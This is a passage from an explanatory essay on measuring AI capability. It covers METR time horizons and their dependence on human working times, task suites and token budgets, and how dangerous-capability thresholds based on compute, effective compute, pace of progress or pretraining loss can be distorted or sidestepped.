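| Qwen3-235B, July 2025, standard to reasoning version | 5.7 | 2.4 | 5.2 |

The two Chinese pairs are the cleaner comparisons because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3's base model to reason, and Alibaba released both Qwen versions in the same month from the same base model. Their gains are smaller than tenfold, partly because the standard versions had already learned some reasoning, so the comparison leaves out part of the benefit. The OpenAI pairs have similar losses, but o3 came out almost a year after GPT-4o and includes other improvements in post-training. Tenfold is a reasonable middle estimate, though the choice between two Llama families alone changes the OpenAI figures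 by a factor of seven or more.

An average over many benchmarks also hides large differences between tasks. In its 2024 announcement *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on a difficult mathematics exam and o1 solved 74%. People preferred answers from an early version of o1 to GPT-4o's by a wide margin for mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. If the exam had a slope of 4 in Ho, Denain and colleagues' formula, the rise from 12% to 74% would be equivalent to using about 90 times the compute at their average Llama slope. On those writing tasks, the same training would be equivalent to no increase in compute.

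These gains count only the compute used in training. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and the user pays for them every time. Many of the scores in the ECI come from models at their highest reasoning settings. If the test limited output tokens, o1 would score lower and its compute-equivalent gain would shrink, so a fair comparison requires reporting how much reasoning the test allowed.

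## Human working time as the reference

People can serve as the reference instead of a model family. The resource is then hours of skilled work, which are easier to picture than 10²⁵ FLOP. But people, unlike the models in a family, have no fixed recipe. They differ in skill and preparation, they get bored, and timing them on many long tasks is expensive.

### From timed people to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the easiest, picking out the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. One of the harder ones, rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times as fast, takes eight hours. The method has four steps:

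1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. The task's length t is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed.
2. Each model attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks every attempt as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, a fitting program finds the h and β that best match its successes in the formula p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t))), where p is the chance of success on a task of length t.
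4. The analyst reads off the length at which p is 50%. At t = h the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the time horizon.

The constant β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A factor of five corresponds to a β of about 0.86. With that β, a model with a two-hour 50% horizon succeeds on 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour tasks.

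A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models usually finish much faster than people when they succeed, but the model's speed does not affect the horizon.

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over those six years, the frontier horizon doubled about every seven months. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

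Human performance enters this conversion only through t, each task's position on the horizontal axis. Anything that changes the recorded times moves the tasks along that axis and changes the horizon, even if no model's success rate changes.

### How well the people know the work

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they start each task without prior context. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current measurements, compares them to new hires or freelancers and says their times probably overestimate how long an expert would take in everyday work.

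Kwa and colleagues measured how familiarity with the code affects working time, using real issues from METR's own code. Maintainers resolved the issues 5 to 18 times faster than contractors did. One issue, which required adding simple comments in ten files, took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93. Models failed at it about 30 times in a row, although they usually manage five-minute tasks. Across the issues, the contractors' times predicted the models' success reasonably well, but the maintainers' times did not.

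So contractor time is the better scale for predicting what a model can do, but an employer deciding whether to delegate a job cares about the time of the person who would otherwise do it. If the same ratios held for long tasks, a 27-hour horizon in contractor time would be 1.5 to 5.4 hours in maintainer time. This extrapolation is very uncertain, because the comparison covers only four issues, each of which took a contractor less than two hours.

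A change that makes a task take people longer can make it easier for a model. Kwa and colleagues took a task that involved finding a fact in a folder of reports and gave the files meaningless names. The time people needed rose from 24 to 53 minutes, while o1's success rate rose from 34% to 50%. The original question had mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for that exact name, found nothing and guessed. When the question no longer included the name, o1 searched more widely.

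### Failed attempts and pay

METR paid contractors bonuses for succeeding and for being faster than others. The bonuses gave contractors a reason to guess quickly or give up early on a hard task and move on to one where they expected to earn more. Of 558 attempts at the tasks longer than about a minute, 286 succeeded, and on the longest tasks the success rate was often below half.

Kwa and colleagues left failed attempts out of the task times. If four people try a task, and two finish after two and three hours while two give up after four and five, the geometric mean of the successful times is 2.4 hours. If the two who gave up would have finished eventually, the geometric mean for all four is at least 3.3 hours, or 35% more.

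*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) applied this idea to METR's data and found that counting failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves them out because many people failed for reasons that have little to do with task length, such as lacking expertise or getting bored. When someone quits out of boredom after ten minutes, we learn very little about whether the task takes two hours or twenty. The best correction is therefore probably smaller than the full one, but it would still raise the horizons.

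The failures also make the people's own measured horizon unexpectedly short. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, but their measured horizon was about 1.5 hours. This is less than a fifth of the time they could have used, whereas a model family converted with its own reference curve gets back roughly its own compute. By that measure, o3 had already overtaken the contractors in 2025. Kwa and colleagues consider the 1.5 hours artificially low because of the pay scheme and don't treat it as comparable with the models' horizons.

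The choice of average also affects the human reference time. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is 2 hours and the ordinary mean is 2.5, which is 25% longer. METR (2026) estimates that using ordinary means would lengthen the average task by about the same percentage. Differences between individuals are the largest source of uncertainty in ErnestScribbler's analysis. If METR's sample were systematically too fast or too slow by the typical spread between people, every horizon would change by a factor of 2.3.

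### Errors that change the doubling time

Despite these changes in the horizons, ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The formula shows why. Suppose better-prepared people are k times faster on every task, so that the new length is t′ = t/k. Then

ln h − ln t = ln h − ln(k·t′) = ln(h/k) − ln t′

The model's success rates don't change, so its new horizon is h/k. Every model's horizon shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between any two models' horizons stays the same. A doubling time of 3.6 months on the old scale is still 3.6 months on the new one.

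The result is different if the correction depends on task length. Suppose the corrected times are t′ = t^a, with t in minutes. The new horizon is then h′ = h^a, and the new β is β/a. Because ln h′ = a·ln h, the logarithm of the horizon grows a times as fast, and the doubling time is divided by a.

With a = 0.8, a 16-hour (960-minute) horizon becomes 960^0.8 = 243 minutes, or about 4 hours. A doubling time of 3.6 months becomes 3.6/0.8 = 4.5 months. The next table compares this case with one in which people are four times faster at everything.

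| Original length | Four times faster throughout | t^0.8, in minutes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 15 seconds | 1 minute |
| 1 hour | 15 minutes | 26 minutes |
| 4 hours | 1 hour | 1.3 hours |
| 16 hours | 4 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 64 hours | 16 hours | 12.3 hours |

The two corrections give nearly the same result at 16 hours. But when a model goes from 4 to 64 hours on the original scale, its value rises by a factor of 16 in the middle column and by a factor of only about 9 in the last.

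Only a large error would change the long-run trend this much. For a to be 0.8, the recorded times would have to be right for one-minute tasks and four times too long for 16-hour tasks. If they were only twice too long at 16 hours, a would be 0.9 and the doubling time 4 months. METR's original tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so a twofold error at one end changes a only slightly.

The recent trend is more sensitive to errors in the human times because it depends on a narrower range of long tasks. Suppose the times are correct up to one hour, then become increasingly too long, reaching twice the correct value at 16 hours. A model that goes from 1 to 16 hours on METR's scale has really gone from 1 to 8. That is three doublings instead of four, so a doubling time of 3.6 months should be 4.8.

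We can't rule out such a drift, because many of the long times are estimates. Kwa and colleagues timed people on 148 of 169 tasks and estimated the other 21. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports human measurements for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the larger set that METR adopted in January 2026. METR's note on limitations credits Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in the long estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

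Estimates of working time can be further off for some tasks than for others. SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, includes annotators' estimates of how long each fix would take an engineer who had already spent a few hours with the code. Kwa and colleagues had contractors attempt six of the fixes. The four estimated at under 15 minutes, with a midpoint of 3.9 minutes, took 33 minutes on average, while the two estimated at one to four hours took about as long as expected.

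The annotators' times for easy tasks are too short by contractor standards, which makes weak models look weaker and progress look faster. From Claude 3 Opus to o1, the horizon rises sixfold on METR's tasks and 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified. The doubling time is 143 days on METR's tasks, using models from 2024, and about 70 days on SWE-bench Verified. The two benchmarks also contain different tasks, so the annotators' estimates may not account for the entire gap.

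Other biases could make progress look slower than it is. Dropping failed attempts shortens the measured times of long tasks most, because people fail at them most often. METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, which ErnestScribbler could not check without more data. If those people were twice as fast as typical contractors at 16-hour tasks but no faster at one-minute tasks, the correct a would be 1.1 and the doubling time 3.3 months. Overestimating the times of long tasks would have the opposite effect, so the direction of the overall error is unclear.

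### Which tasks go into the suite

The January 2026 update also shows how much the choice of tasks matters. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, partly to fix confusing instructions and scoring errors. It kept the same method but moved to new software for running the tests, which had a relatively small effect.

| Model | Horizon, old tasks | Horizon, new tasks | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
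| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

From this version of GPT-4 to GPT-5, METR's time horizon rises 16-fold (four doublings) on the old tasks and 59-fold (nearly six doublings) on the new ones. Switching to the new tasks shortens the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

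The 16 hours that METR measured for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it tested in March 2026, can't be compared directly with the 27 hours it reported in November, because the November tasks are new. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes tasks with estimated human times far longer than those in the original suite. Joining the two figures would suggest less than one doubling in eight months, far slower than the reported 3.6 months per doubling. Measuring a trend requires testing older and newer models on the same tasks.

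Larger changes in the subject of the tasks have larger effects on the horizon. METR found horizons in mathematics fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for operating a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived images poorly. In one set of paid freelance jobs, OpenAI found no relation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. If human time does not predict success at all, the logistic curve is flat and gives no meaningful horizon.

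METR's tasks are also tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer ones on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear scoring, an environment that changes on its own, or irreversible mistakes. The average task had 3.2 of these features, whereas writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. Each extra feature lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. With a β of 0.86, a drop from 50% to 42% shortens the horizon by about 30%. Success rates improved about as fast on the messier tasks as on the tidier ones, so messiness may act more like the constant k than like the exponent a, at least up to eight features, the most any task had.

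Evidence from outside METR's suite is less reassuring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI for real research. At an 80% success rate, the METR-style horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's, and Naam finds the gap growing. However, the METR-style horizons are extrapolated from ECI scores, so the ratios combine extrapolation error with real differences between benchmark tasks and research. They are stronger evidence that the gap is large than of its exact size.

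The November update also included work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who sees only the 27-hour figure would not expect either result.

### Few long tasks and the shape of the curve

Tokenfeed's *the benchmarks have blinked first* reports METR's result for Claude Mythos Preview as a horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The upper end is more than six times the lower, a gap equal to nearly ten months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months. On its page of current measurements, METR marks everything above 16 hours as unreliable with the task suite it used.

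Only five of the 228 tasks were at the long end of the range. If a model's horizon depended on five tasks alone, going from two successes to three would raise it by a factor of 2.6, with β fixed at 0.86. Repeating the attempts adds less information than their number suggests, because a model's attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of cases a model either succeeded on every attempt at a task or failed on every attempt. If attempts were independent, as the usual fit assumes, this would happen about 60% of the time.

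With so few long tasks, the horizon depends heavily on the slope fitted to shorter ones. A model that succeeds on 77% of four-hour tasks has a horizon of 16 hours if the slope β is 0.86, 11 hours if it is 1.2, and 29 hours if it is 0.6. The error rule for fitted curves applies here too, since a shallower curve makes the crossing point less certain.

The fitting program can also affect β. METR uses regularization, a penalty that discourages extreme values of the fitted constants. In March 2026 it corrected a mistake in how it applied this penalty. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that Claude Opus 4.6's horizon then fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.0, although the model and its answers had not changed.

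Nguyen and Fithian also question the assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. They reanalysed 26 models on the 228 tasks without that assumption and found that difficulty rose nearly linearly over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

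Their curves predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version did. The two versions differed most for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new horizons fell outside METR's original 95% intervals. The flat stretch matters less for today's models, because their horizons are far beyond it. Nobody knows whether there is another flat stretch past 30 hours, where there are no tasks.

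Nguyen and Fithian plotted their estimates of each model's underlying ability without converting them into human time. After rescaling, these estimates nearly matched METR's horizons. METR's plot may therefore be a good record of ability on these tasks even where its labels in minutes are wrong.

The shape of the curve matters even more for high reliability. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes a different curve, in which a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then halves each time the task length increases by the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is 27 hours on both curves, this one puts the 99% horizon at about 23 minutes, while the logistic curve with a β of 0.86 puts it at about 8 minutes. METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would require about 300 very different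 tasks of each length, with almost no faulty ones.

More long tasks would help, but they are hard to make. A reply in a discussion of the forum post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* estimates that METR's incomplete set of human times took several researcher-years of work. It also notes that most tasks of 16 hours or more are not self-contained, so self-contained versions become less realistic as they get longer. *i underestimated ai capabilities again*, written by a METR researcher early in 2026, guesses that horizons on tasks like METR's will pass 100 hours by the end of the year and doubts that METR can create the tasks to measure this. The 27 hours reported in November can't confirm or refute that guess because they come from a different set of tasks.

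### The model's spending limit

A time horizon also depends on the model's budget, which is usually a limit on tokens. Kwa and colleagues found that all their models did better with larger budgets, but most stopped improving much well below the limit, so a somewhat higher or lower limit would hardly have changed their horizons.

In a July 2026 note on measures of ability, METR observes that newer models tend to gain most at high spending, where they reach scores that earlier models could hardly have reached at any price. A low spending limit therefore holds back strong models more than weak ones, which makes progress look slower. Some evaluators have set a limit anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute capped its agents at 2.5 million tokens and reported that, without the cap, they succeeded so often that it could not calculate time horizons.

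The size of the effect depends on the slope, β. If a limit halves a model's odds of success on every task, its horizon falls by a factor of 2^(1/β), or 2.2 when β is 0.86. A limit that affects only long tasks would also change β.

People and models do not get equal budgets. Kwa and colleagues compared the cost of successful model runs with the cost of paying a human expert about $144 an hour, and more than 80% of the runs cost less than a tenth as much as the expert. For most tasks, they could have spent several times as much on the model, perhaps with better results, and still paid less than for a person.

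### Binary, continuous and expenditure horizons

METR's July note treats score as a function of spending, s_H(x) for people and s_A(x) for an AI agent, and defines several ways to compare the two curves. Spending can be measured in time, but money is easier to compare because models and people work at very different speeds. Spending should include all costs, including those of any experiments the model or the person runs.

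A binary horizon starts from a target score and the amount people spend to reach it. The agent gets a fixed budget and passes if it reaches the target. METR's usual time horizon combines such results from many tasks into one number. A continuous horizon keeps the agent's actual score. If the agent spends x̄, its horizon is

s_H⁻¹(s_A(x̄))

which is the amount people would spend to get the same score. The expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as people who spend the same amount.

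Suppose an engineer wants to speed up a program, and each improvement earns points. People cost $100 an hour and score s_H(x) = √x, where x is the number of dollars spent. The agent scores s_A(x) = 5·x^(1/4), so it starts well but improves more slowly.

| Agent's budget | Agent's score | Cost of that score with people | Continuous horizon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $16 | 10 | $100 | 1 hour |
| $256 | 20 | $400 | 4 hours |
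| $625 | 25 | $625 | 6.25 hours |
| $10,000 | 50 | $2,500 | 25 hours |

The same agent has a continuous horizon of 1 hour or 25 hours, depending on its budget. On a binary test against four hours of human work, it fails with $16 and passes with $256. Its expenditure horizon is $625 whatever its budget, because that is where the agent's curve crosses the human one, and above that amount people give better value.

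The continuous horizon uses more of the information in each score than the binary one, so it needs fewer tasks for the same precision, but it also needs the whole human curve. Kwa and colleagues tried a different, simpler variant that kept partial marks but still looked for an average score of 50%. It gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a horizon of nearly two hours instead of about one, mainly because earning half marks is easier than matching a person half the time.

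The expenditure horizon removes the arbitrary budget but can be unstable, because small errors can shift the crossing point a long way when the curves are nearly parallel. If the agent's scores rise by 10%, the crossing point in the example moves from $625 to about $915. If the agent's exponent were 0.45 instead of 0.25 and the curves still crossed at $625, the same 10% rise would move the crossing point to about $4,200.

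All three measures can fail when the agent beats people at every budget, but not under the same conditions. Suppose a better agent scores 2√x, twice the human score at the same budget.

- The expenditure horizon has no finite value, because the curves never cross.
- The binary horizon is also undefined if the agent gets as much money for each task as people spent on it. The agent then passes every task, and the results show only that its horizon is longer than the longest task. With a smaller fixed budget it would fail on long enough tasks, and the horizon would be finite but would depend on that budget.
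- The continuous horizon is still defined. With $100 the agent scores 20, which would cost $400 with people, so its horizon is four hours. This measure breaks down only when the agent's score is higher than people reach with any amount of time, for example if no person ever got past 18.

Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat the skilled people they tested on METR's coding and optimization tasks. For such tasks, METR's note suggests comparing the cost of reaching a fixed score. In its example, reaching a score of 20 costs $400 with people and $100 with the better agent, and the ratio of human cost to agent cost is four at every score. For the weaker agent in the table, the ratio falls from 6.25 at a score of 10 to 0.25 at a score of 50. This comparison still requires a score that people can reach.

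## What the distortions mean for dangerous-capability thresholds

A dangerous-capability threshold is a level of ability at which a law or a developer's policy requires new tests, stronger safeguards or a halt. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so the people who write thresholds choose a unit to stand in for it. Each unit leaves something unspecified that can determine whether a model crosses the threshold.

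| Unit | Example | Left open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raw training compute | 10²⁵ FLOP, in the EU's AI Act | How much ability the compute produces |
| Effective compute | A fourfold rise, in Anthropic's first policy | The reference methods, the scale and the test |
| Human time | Software tasks of two to eight hours, an Anthropic checkpoint from 2024 | Whose time counts |
| Pace of progress | Twice the earlier rate, in Anthropic's July 2026 policy | The earlier period and the scale |
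| Pretraining loss | A common limit for all developers, in a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist | The number, the test text and the tokenizer |

Maintainers of METR's code worked 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. If models' time horizons double every 3.6 months and those ratios hold for longer tasks, models reach an eight-hour horizon measured in maintainer time 8 to 15 months after they reach one measured in contractor time.

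### Raw compute in law

Legislators have mostly defined their thresholds in raw compute. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first such threshold, at 10²⁶ FLOP, but President Trump revoked the order on returning to office. The EU followed in 2024 with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. That same year, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which also included a compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. A later California law, SB 53, uses 10²⁶ FLOP.

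Even measuring raw compute requires a rule for what to count, and *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, points out that no agreed standard exists. Most estimates include only the final pretraining run. The EU's AI Act also counts other work done before release to improve the model, including generating synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Biden's executive order left synthetic data out. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating that text took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining, according to a post that Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff.

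The rule for later training matters more. SB 1047 would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning used more than 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI turned GPT-4o into o1 with less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute, and the GPQA Diamond score rose from 48% to 77%. A tenth of even a 10²⁶ FLOP run is 10²⁵ FLOP, so an improvement of that size could have stayed well under SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold.

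### From effective compute to the pace of progress

The first company policies used effective compute as an easy-to-calculate signal for when to run more demanding tests. Anthropic's September 2023 policy called for a full evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute. OpenAI's December 2023 policy called for one after any rise of more than twofold or after a "major algorithmic breakthrough". Google DeepMind's May 2024 policy aimed for one after every sixfold rise and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

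None of the three companies named a reference recipe, so nobody can tell whether OpenAI's trigger is as strict as it looks compared with the others. If OpenAI's reference curve were twice as steep as Anthropic's, a twofold rise on OpenAI's scale would be a fourfold rise (2² = 4) on Anthropic's, and both companies would test at the same point. Larsen also notes that Anthropic's definition did not cover post-training methods that greatly improve performance on real tasks but leave the loss unchanged.

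Such a gap may have mattered in June 2024, when Anthropic announced that Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 3 Opus but did not reach the fourfold threshold for the full set of tests. On Anthropic's own test of coding agents, the new model solved 64% of the problems and Opus solved 38%. With an illustrative benchmark slope of 2 and Ho, Denain and colleagues' average Llama slope, that rise is equivalent to about 24 times the compute. Anthropic may still have been right by its own measure, since one coding test doesn't measure general ability and the loss could have improved much less. But the purpose of a safety policy is to manage what an agent can do, and the two measures could differ widely on that.

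Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger in its October 2024 version and added another for six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. It also defined a "dramatic acceleration" of AI research as a one-year rise in the effective compute of the world's best model equal to two average years of progress between early 2018 and early 2024. Anthropic estimated the average year at 35-fold, which put the threshold at 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. Squaring the yearly rate also squares any error in it. A true average of 20-fold would put the threshold at 400-fold, and one of 60-fold would put it at 3,600-fold. Published estimates of the part of the yearly rate due to better methods alone range from threefold to sixtyfold.

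The version in force since July 2026 compares rates of progress directly. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes its two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the cause must plausibly be AI automating the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Anthropic no longer needs to estimate effective compute, but it still has to choose a scale for progress and decide when AI began to contribute much.

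OpenAI and Google DeepMind also define thresholds relative to past rates of progress. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its critical level of self-improvement at completing a generational improvement, such as that from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained over several months. The framework specifies the period used for comparison, which Anthropic's wording does not, but it doesn't define a generation. Google DeepMind's first framework gave tripling the pace of algorithmic progress as an example of a critical level. Its February 2025 version refers only to progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", without giving a number.

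### How overtraining hides a ninefold rise

Overtraining, which means giving a small model far more data than the compute-optimal amount, can defeat a trigger written in raw compute.

Suppose a developer trains a compute-optimal model with N parameters on 20N tokens, which takes 120N² FLOP by C = 6ND. The developer's next model has a third of the parameters and sees nine times the data. It takes 6 × N/3 × 180N = 360N² FLOP and performs about as well as the first. The developer then trains a compute-optimal successor with 3N parameters on 60N tokens, which takes 1,080N² FLOP. Each step triples the compute, so neither reaches a fourfold trigger, even though the two together raise compute ninefold. Almost all of the improvement comes in the second step.

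Besiroglu and colleagues' refit of the Chinchilla law shows how a trigger based on predicted performance would apply to the same three models. In the table, N is 70 billion, and a model's effective compute is the compute that a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter would need to reach the same predicted loss.

| Model | Raw compute, FLOP | Rise | Predicted loss | Effective compute, FLOP | Rise |
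| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5.9 × 10²³ | | 1.976 | 5.9 × 10²³ | |
| Overtrained | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 1.972 | 6.7 × 10²³ | 1.14 |
| Successor | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 3 | 1.925 | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 |

The trigger now ignores the overtrained model, which is hardly better than the first, and fires on the successor.

This works only if the developer calculates effective compute from performance. It could instead multiply raw compute by a fixed factor for its improved methods, measured on compute-optimal models. All three models use the same methods, so the factor cancels and both rises are again three. Anthropic's early definition mentioned tracking capabilities through measures such as loss, which suggests a calculation from performance, but the company did not publish the details.

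The loophole also depends on which earlier model the rule uses as its baseline. If the baseline is the last fully tested model, and the developer skips the full tests for the overtrained model, the successor has nine times the baseline compute and the trigger fires. The rise stays hidden if the baseline is always the previous model. It also stays hidden if the developer voluntarily runs the full tests on the overtrained model, because this extra testing raises the baseline to 360N² FLOP although ability has barely changed.

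### Judging acceleration from a trend

A threshold at twice the earlier pace requires estimating the slope before and after the acceleration. Anthropic did this with its capability index, the AECI, in the April 2026 system card (the technical report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. If the trend breaks at Claude Opus 4.5, growth rises from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, a factor of 1.86. If it breaks at the next model, Opus 4.6, growth rises from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. The same scores are therefore just under a twofold threshold or far over it, depending on which model is chosen as the breakpoint.

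The steeper slope depends mostly on the two months between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview a month later with the same score, a line through those two models would have been about a third shallower, and the factor would have been closer to 2.9.

The baseline also changes. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic put the older trend at 13.6 points a year, based on eight models. Dividing 28.8 by 13.6 instead of 15.5 gives 2.1, which is over the threshold, although combining figures from two versions of an index is risky. Opus 4.7 was only one point above the older trend line, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. But the calculation uses only record scores, so it excluded Opus 4.7, which scored lower than Mythos Preview. A model that returns to the old trend therefore can't lower the measured acceleration unless it sets a record.

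Whether the pace of progress has doubled also depends on the scale. Suppose capability S rises steadily by 0.55 a year, the frontier rate that Ho, Denain and colleagues found. On the scale e^S, which fits the benchmark results equally well, each year's gain is 73% larger than the last. A developer using that scale would see the pace double after 15 months of steady progress on S.

The most thorough outside check is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and held about fifteen interviews. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to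 2.9.

When METR included all developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR gave two possible explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would support the higher estimate.

An objection to reading this as automated research is that trends have broken at different times in different places:

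| Measure | Developers | Break | Later rate ÷ earlier rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best public ECI score | All | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| METR's time horizon | All | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| AECI | Anthropic | October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Loss on private code | OpenAI | February 2026 | 7 |

Epoch AI associates the first two breaks with reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning. AI systems contributed little to research in early 2024, yet the pace on the public index nearly doubled. A doubling alone is therefore weak evidence of automation, so the threshold depends heavily on Anthropic's second condition, which concerns the cause of the doubling. In nostalgebraist's breakdown of the public index by company, OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's only in late 2025, so part of Anthropic's acceleration could come from adopting similar methods later.

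METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI. Gains from one-off catching up should also fade, whereas METR's estimate covers a full year. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers. Outsiders can therefore check little of the evidence that AI is causing the AECI to rise faster, although they can check much of the evidence for the faster rise itself.

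Cotra concludes that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, while the company stated in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is consistent with both positions because its interval extends well to either side of 2. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

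A doubled pace is also a late signal, by Cotra's reasoning. If effective compute grows at the rate g_c + g_m, with g_c from compute and g_m from better methods, doubling that rate while compute grows as before requires methods to improve faster by a factor of

(g_c + 2g_m)/g_m = 2 + g_c/g_m

With compute growing 4.5-fold a year and methods improving sixfold, this is 2.8. With methods improving only threefold, it is 3.4, so the disputed rates of past progress affect this figure too. Cotra uses two to three.

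Better methods require both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If these matter equally and experiment compute does not speed up, researchers' output must rise by the square of the gain in methods, so a two- to threefold gain in methods requires four to nine times the output. Cotra raises this to perhaps ten, because improvements get harder to find, and notes that Anthropic staff informally report about twelve. Other estimates vary widely. Anthropic had earlier put the gain needed to double the pace of progress at about 40-fold, whereas Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by a factor of 1.75. If any of these figures is roughly right, AI will have transformed a company's research well before a twofold threshold on overall progress is reached.

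### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes using loss to set a limit, not just a trigger. Developers would agree on a level, based on loss and other measurements, and not go past it until they reached a safety milestone. His example is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. One advantage of loss is that developers can measure it before post-training. Kaplan agrees that it helps forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

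Kaplan nevertheless has three objections, which oaoage summarizes:

- Loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning.
- A developer can move the number by changing how it trains the model or formats the test.
- A limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model.

A shared test with a common unit could address part of the second objection, and it is needed anyway because companies' tokenizers differ. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's tokenizer cuts text into more pieces than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token of Anthropic's models. If one company's model has a loss of 0.80 and another company's equally good model uses 20% more tokens for the same text, the second model's loss is 0.80/1.2 = 0.67. A limit of 0.68 would stop the second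 company but let the first continue. Mowshowitz would be content at first to track each company's loss across its own successive models, which gives useful information about that company's progress but doesn't provide a common limit.

The third objection, which Lorica attributes to Anthropic, is that developers would spend the waiting time finding better ways to train. It is harder to answer because a better measurement doesn't remove the incentive to do this. Larsen and colleagues similarly note that a developer could keep improving its methods during the pause and then catch up quickly once the limit was lifted, and that someone could steal the methods in the meantime. They still support the proposal, because a temporary delay does harm only if faster progress afterwards outweighs the time gained. They would prefer to add an outside adjudicator and restrictions on research into better pretraining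 methods.

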